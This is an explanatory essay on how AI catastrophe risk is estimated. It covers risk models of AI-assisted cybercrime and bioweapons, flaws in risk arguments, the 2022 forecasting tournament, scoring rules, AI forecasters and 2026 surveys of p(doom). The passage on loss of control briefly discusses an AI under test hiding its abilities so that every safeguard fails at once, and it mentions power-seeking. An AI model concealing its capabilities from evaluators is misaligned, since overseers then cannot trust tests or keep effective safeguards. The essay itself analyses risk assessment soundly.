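Small changes in several parameters can multiply into a large change in damage. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £1 million. The yearly damage is £100 million. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 7% and £1.1 million, the damage more than doubles to £231 million, although no parameter rises by more than 40%.

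In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues' models gave a higher risk with the AI available in late 2025 than without AI. The risk was much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. No single parameter explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell with late-2025 AI. Those estimates reflected an assumption that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Part of the apparent fall may also have come from how uncertainty was handled in the estimates.

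Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, the researchers told an AI model to play five kinds of cybersecurity expert. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The results from simulated experts may therefore be too low. The risk models also leave out any improvement in defences, which would make their results too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

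Building risk models takes a lot of work, and the results still rest on opinions. But these opinions are about smaller questions, and some of them, unlike a p(doom), can be tested within a year or two. One of the models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks of a certain kind once AI can complete every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. If it doesn't appear, they will know which part of the model to re-examine.

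### Wider searches for what could go wrong

Nine scenarios cover only a small part of the risk from AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader search. Assessors go through a system's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. They trace the harm's wider effects on society and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

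Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that cover whole orders of magnitude because they don't think the evidence supports exact probabilities. The uncertainty grows quickly when a scenario requires several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may accurately reflect the evidence, but it could extend far above and below a government's break-even probability. Murray and colleagues also worry that such a systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors might do best to search broadly, then build detailed models of the few scenarios that look most serious.

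Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned about disasters that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* starts from an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta in a south-westerly wind. They want people to do this regularly for AI. One team would write a detailed account of a disaster. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would then estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would combine those estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start again with a new story.

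Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. A person who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge its probability. The underwriters could also reduce exaggerated fears by giving an implausible story a very low probability.

The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, though. Insurers mainly had to estimate their losses, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they insured nearby, and didn't have to estimate how likely the bomb was. With AI, the probability is often the harder part, and underwriters have no more past catastrophes to learn from than anyone else. Nor can anyone tell how many important stories are missing, and even after a hundred, the next could describe a greater danger than all the others combined.

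### Where the inputs come from

All these methods need numbers for their steps, and these can be hard to get, as they are for biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers.

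Most participants expected AI not to perform that well until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already close to the higher figure. But their answers are hard to reconcile, because they gave a lower risk, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which sounds much more dangerous than a high score on a test. They thought that better protection of AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could reduce the risk to 0.4%.

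A laboratory trial soon gave some direct evidence about what non-experts can do with AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that resembled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models with their safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

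Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. However, the AI group did better on some parts of the work and got further on average before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate.

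The trial informs only one of the inputs that a model of this risk would need:

| Input | What the trial measured |
| --- | --- |
| How many people would try to cause an epidemic | Nothing |
| Whether they could get the materials and equipment | Nothing, because the laboratory supplied them |
| Whether a novice could do the main laboratory steps | Success at separate, partly simplified tasks, with the AI of mid-2025 |
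| Whether a novice could complete the whole project | Nothing |
| Whether releasing the virus would kill 100,000 people | Nothing |

It also provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. AI has improved considerably since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Forecasters responded to the trial roughly as this table suggests they should. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell only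 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median risk estimate a little more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. That would make sense if, for example, novices accounted for about a third of the original risk and the rest came from people the trial didn't study, such as trained scientists who might cause an accident.

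### When the model is wrong

Even if every input is correct, the model that combines them may be flawed. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose an AI company uses a risk model to argue that its new system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that other people shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of a catastrophe if the company's argument is sound, and the argument could be flawed.

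Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Even if it does, a catastrophe is still unlikely, with a probability of one in a thousand. The total is:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

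The risk is about a thousand times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the company improved its system until the model's estimate fell to one in ten billion, the total risk would hardly change. Having somebody check the argument would do much more good.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Researchers who checked a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. The flaw can be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, or in the calculations. If each of these has a 99% chance of being good enough,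 the whole argument has only about a 97% chance. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but their model was flawed.

The formula also needs a probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which is usually the hardest number to justify. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total to about two in a billion. The formula therefore can't establish the true risk, but it does show that a company has to defend two more numbers before anyone should accept its estimate of one in a billion.

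This correction matters most for extreme estimates. A small chance of error makes little difference to a p(doom) of 10%, but it lowers an estimate close to 100%. Suppose an argument makes someone 99% sure of extinction, but it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and they would put the risk at 10% if it were. Their overall estimate should be about 81%.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But two risk models that rely on the same tests of an AI system aren't independent, because a mistake in the tests would affect both.

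### Why misuse is easier to model

SaferAI could begin with cybercrime because criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI. Past attacks give the models a baseline, and researchers can ask what AI changes. Loss of control has no such baseline, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They still expect their method to work there, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but so far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

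Wisakanto and colleagues explain that AI is harder to analyse than a power station because engineers can divide a station into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a large neural network. A capable AI may also find a way to cause harm that the analysts never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare such an AI to "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

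Human criminals look for unexpected methods too, so cybersecurity analysts have to keep updating their models. But the analysts know a good deal about what criminals want, how much money they have and how often the police catch them. They can also test the AI a criminal might use without worrying much that the criminal will affect the test. When researchers study loss of control, the AI they are testing is itself the possible attacker, and it may hide what it can do.

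Hidden abilities could make every safeguard that depends on the tests fail together (a common-cause failure). Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is hiding its abilities, and that each safeguard would then fail half the time. The chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 800. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included this possibility in their models, it would matter more than any other parameter.

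Carlsmith's six premises amount to a simple risk model of loss of control, but their probabilities rest almost entirely on judgement. No benchmark yet has a known relationship to the chance that an AI would seek power, whereas performance on a hacking test is at least plausibly related to the success of a cyberattack. Researchers can measure some later steps, such as how often a monitoring system catches harmful actions they have told an AI to attempt. Those measurements are less useful if an AI acting on its own would behave differently.

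Touzet and colleagues looked at five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them use fixed requirements as well as probabilities to guard against their worst accidents. A reactor designer, for example, might have to show that the plant can survive the loss of any one pump, however rarely pumps fail. AI developers can't give similar guarantees, because they train their systems instead of designing each part and don't fully understand the result. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that people can prove is safe.

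Even a good model of misuse might not estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe. SaferAI's models estimate only yearly damage in dollars, and Murray and colleagues say the models probably underestimate the risk of extreme losses. The biorisk study covered an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. One that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 8,000 times as deadly. To get a p(doom) from these models, a forecaster would still have to judge how likely such a disaster is to grow until humanity could not recover.

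## Whether forecasting records show whom to believe

Even with a good model of AI risk, the last steps depend on somebody's judgement, and people usually decide whose judgement to trust by looking at track records. Nobody has a record of predicting extinction, but some people have good records on elections, wars and prices, and others know a great deal about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, brought both groups together, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

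### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they worked alone at first and later in teams that exchanged written arguments and summarised them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction.

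Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
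| Death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 200 for extinction by 2030, although few people have practice with probabilities as small as one in a million.

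The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite payments for good arguments. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about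 the next few years.

Participants who commented on the announcement had more ordinary explanations. One doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complex subject. Another recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, where feedback often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These conditions made it hard to change anyone's mind, so the result doesn't show that the two groups could never agree.

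The two groups' estimates of the probability differed eightfold, but both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

### Rewarding guesses about other people's guesses

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger had developed it with Tetlock and others. It resembles Keynes's example of a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Readers can win that contest without considering which faces are prettiest, but reciprocal scoring is supposed to make forecasters look for the truth because they expect the others to look for it too.

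*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching, so they can win without doing any work.

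But suppose Anna always works hard and the others know that someone does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by giving the answer that hard work produces, so they work hard too. This also assumes that people who work hard expect one another to reach the same answer. In practice, the method splits skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median.

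Karger and colleagues discuss ways this could go wrong. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic could win by copying their optimism. Someone with private information might leave it out of their forecast because the other team won't know it. Large teams reduce this second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

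The method did well in a test on questions with known answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real events, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and their estimates largely converged.

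In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave much lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 than their groups did overall. The median was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who were better at predicting others' forecasts were also better at predicting AI, both groups' overall medians would be too high.

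Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from knowing their colleagues.

The assumption about hard work also has a problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. The tournament gives them some support, since its participants were still eightfold apart after months of work. There was therefore no single answer that careful people could expect one another to reach. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge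 in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even forecasters who converge may share a misconception.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks, and to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025:

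| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent, and all four answers largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Together, the answers therefore favour the experts by more than 3.7 to 1 but probably by much less than 65 to 1.

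Experts also expected too much change in some other fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study. This would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' less accurate, even if neither group had special insight.

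Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

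The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had all given a low risk of extinction, or all a high one, that would have been a reason to favour their view. The scores may not have separated good forecasters from lucky ones very well, because there were only 38 questions and many were easy for an algorithm. A modest correlation could still appear when more answers are known in 2030.

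### Who saw AI progress coming?

More recent forecasts about AI show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

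Todd also criticizes his own forecasting record. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

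Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for several other benchmarks were also fairly close, though the forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

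Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have been more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. A forecaster could therefore have a poor record on benchmarks and a good one on effects, and it isn't obvious which record matters more for judging the risk of catastrophe.

People who always predict rapid progress also look accurate during a period of rapid progress, just as investors who always buy look skilled when the stock market is rising. Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, but they have commercial reasons to be optimistic and would probably have made similar predictions if progress had stalled. Finding out whether they can tell fast periods from slow ones would require scoring their predictions in both.

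### Would a record expose a bad habit?

The claim by Narayanan and Kapoor that a forecaster could habitually overestimate rare events without it showing depends on how researchers score forecasts. These are the two usual rules, written as penalties for a yes-or-no question:

Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

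Under both rules, people get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. But the rules treat rare events very differently. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but the second person's logarithmic penalty is three times the first's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risks for this reason.

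Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or around a trillion under the Brier rule, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

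The reason is that G's mistake costs very little. Write c for G's minimum of 1%. When the true probability p is below c, G's expected extra logarithmic penalty is approximately:

c − p + p × ln(p ÷ c)

Averaged over all values of p from zero to c, this is c ÷ 4. Only one question in a hundred has a p that low, so G's average disadvantage over all questions is:

d = c × c ÷ 4 = 0.000025 per question

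Luck has a far larger effect. The variance of a single logarithmic penalty, a measure of how widely it scatters, is 1/4, and comparing two separate sets of questions doubles it. For F to have a 95% chance of leading, the expected lead must be 1.645 times the typical size of the random variation. The number of forecasts each person needs is therefore:

N = 1.645² × 2 × 1/4 ÷ d² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they worked only with powers of c and left out the constants. The same steps for the Brier rule give about 2 trillion forecasts, more than anyone could make.

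But these enormous numbers come mostly from giving F and G different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out what happens if both answer the same ones, and the answer is very different. F and G then give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100, so their luck on those questions cancels out exactly. All the remaining variation comes from the rare events. The variance of the difference between their penalties is only about c² ÷ 4 per question, so:

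N = 1.645² × (c² ÷ 4) ÷ (c² ÷ 4)² = 1.645² × 4 ÷ c² ≈ 108,000

About 1,080 of these questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events will happen. F gains a total of about 5.4 points on the events that don't happen and loses about 2.7 points on the few that do. With so few events happening, the bell-curve approximation behind the formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, and an exact calculation gives nearly 140,000. The Brier rule does just as well here, since the same approximation gives about 80,000 questions for it instead of 2 trillion.

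G's record can reveal its miscalibration even without a comparison to F. Among 108,000 forecasts, G says "1%" about 1,080 times. If G were well calibrated, about 11 of those events should happen, but only about five do. A well-calibrated forecaster would see so few only about 4% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable, although no human could supply the evidence, because answering enough questions would take about 30 years at ten a day. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A thousand questions about whether different banks will fail next month provide much less evidence than a thousand independent questions, because a single financial crisis could determine all the answers.

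### AI forecasters

An AI system could answer 100,000 questions, and the best ones now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on questions about events that haven't happened yet. The institute generates some of the questions automatically from data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

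When superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, noted that Nate Silver had expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while Tyler Cowen had expected one or two. Cowen was much closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time.

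Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. The institute itself says its method of extending their scores to later questions becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

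Another criticism concerns the questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that merely copied the price would have had an excellent record. The AI systems may still be good forecasters, but it is unclear how much they add to the information already in the price.

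A separate contest without the old baseline was also nearly even. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

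AI forecasters could therefore help with the problem of rare events. Researchers could ask one system about thousands of unlikely events, check how often its 1% forecasts come true, and correct for any bias. They would still not know whether the correction applied to AI catastrophe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI progress as an anomaly, a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. Human and AI superforecasters have kept underestimating it. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

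### What a good record can transfer

A forecasting record is good evidence about a new question if the new question calls for the same skill. On the tournament's first 38 questions, the most useful skill seems to have been expecting things to continue as they were, and extinction would be the most extreme departure from that. An algorithm that always predicts no change performed comparably to experts and superforecasters. It puts the probability of human extinction at zero, and its forecasts of survival will be correct for as long as anyone is alive to check them, but that isn't evidence that extinction is impossible. A superforecaster's low estimate deserves little extra trust if it comes from the same habit of expecting no change.

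Superforecasters' skill didn't fully transfer even to questions about AI benchmarks, which had clear answers within three years. This is a reason to give less weight to their 0.38% estimate. But predicting that AI will become very capable is different from predicting what it will do then, so the benchmark results aren't a reason to adopt the experts' 3% instead.

The tournament allows a rough estimate of how much the record on AI progress should matter. After it ended, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They defined this as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Hadshar gives the medians for those who answered:

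| | Risk from AI by 2100 | Extinction risk if such AI arrives by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The second question didn't specify the cause of extinction, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. If the speed of recent progress convinced everyone that such AI was certain to arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate would rise more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, but the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after very capable AI arrived, and no one has a track record of forecasting that.

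Records can still improve the earlier steps of an estimate like Carlsmith's. People who have predicted AI's abilities well deserve more weight on when systems could outperform humans at scientific research, and people who have predicted its economic effects well deserve more weight on how fast companies would use those systems. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that even for forecasts of when general AI will arrive, too few predictions have been settled to test calibration. One of the tournament's questions will help a little in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

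For the later steps, the obstacle is a lack of comparable events. If we had a few hundred independent cases of a civilisation building AI more capable than itself, counting the outcomes would usually be enough to tell a true risk of 3% from one of 0.38%. A forecaster's results on elections or share prices can't replace those cases, however many questions the forecaster has answered.

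## What the published estimates measure

Nobody has a track record of forecasting what very capable AI will do once it exists, so people who want a number mostly turn to surveys. The main surveys of 2026 produced estimates from below 1% to above 50%. Part of that range reflects disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from whom the researchers surveyed, what they counted as a catastrophe, and how they asked the question.

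### The main results of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now also runs a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI and reported the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four AI models forecast the same kind of event. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' forecasts with the panel's.

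Other estimates come from different kinds of respondents. The organisers of a February summit on existential risk polled leading figures in AI safety who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymised answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the question to 241 AI models.

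| Group | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| AIRO (four AI models) | September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
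| 272 experts in the MIT study | September–November 2025, published June 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks (a mean) |
| 89 people at a Harvard event | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies go largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| 241 AI models | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

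Before 2026 the most widely quoted figure was 5%. It comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. Kauk reused one of the survey's questions word for word, and Kestin and Soares adapted the same question, so the survey is useful for comparison.

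### A tenth of humanity or $100 billion

The LEAP experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050. They gave a 62% chance that by then AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel gave both answers in the same survey, so the difference comes entirely from the outcome being forecast.

The MIT study's threshold for "catastrophic" was much closer to the second of these. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, but the MIT study required only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, even if nobody died. Those two thresholds are oddly matched, since they equate one death with $100,000. For some of its smaller disasters, AIRO equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and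 that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify.

For a similar threshold of harm, the LEAP experts' estimates don't look much lower than those of MIT's experts. Assuming that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, the LEAP experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Without that assumption, the chance by 2031 is roughly 16%.

The answer format may also have raised the MIT figures. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%, and the highest average for any risk was 21.5%. The experts can't all have done this, because their averages differed between risks, but offering five levels encourages people to give some points to each. Even when the experts assumed that governments and companies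 would take cost-effective precautions, their estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including AI that works less accurately for some groups of people than for others.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and defines "catastrophic" further down. Anyone who repeats the finding without the definition will make people think experts expect something far worse than they do.

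The safety leaders' 25% may include risks from causes other than AI, because the organisers asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 without saying that AI had to be the cause. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts about a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, their median was 10%, twice their figure for AI alone.

That still leaves two outcomes that only partly overlap. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament judged extinction a quarter as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity. But people could permanently lose power without anybody dying, and LEAP's definition would not count that. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

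### Who answers

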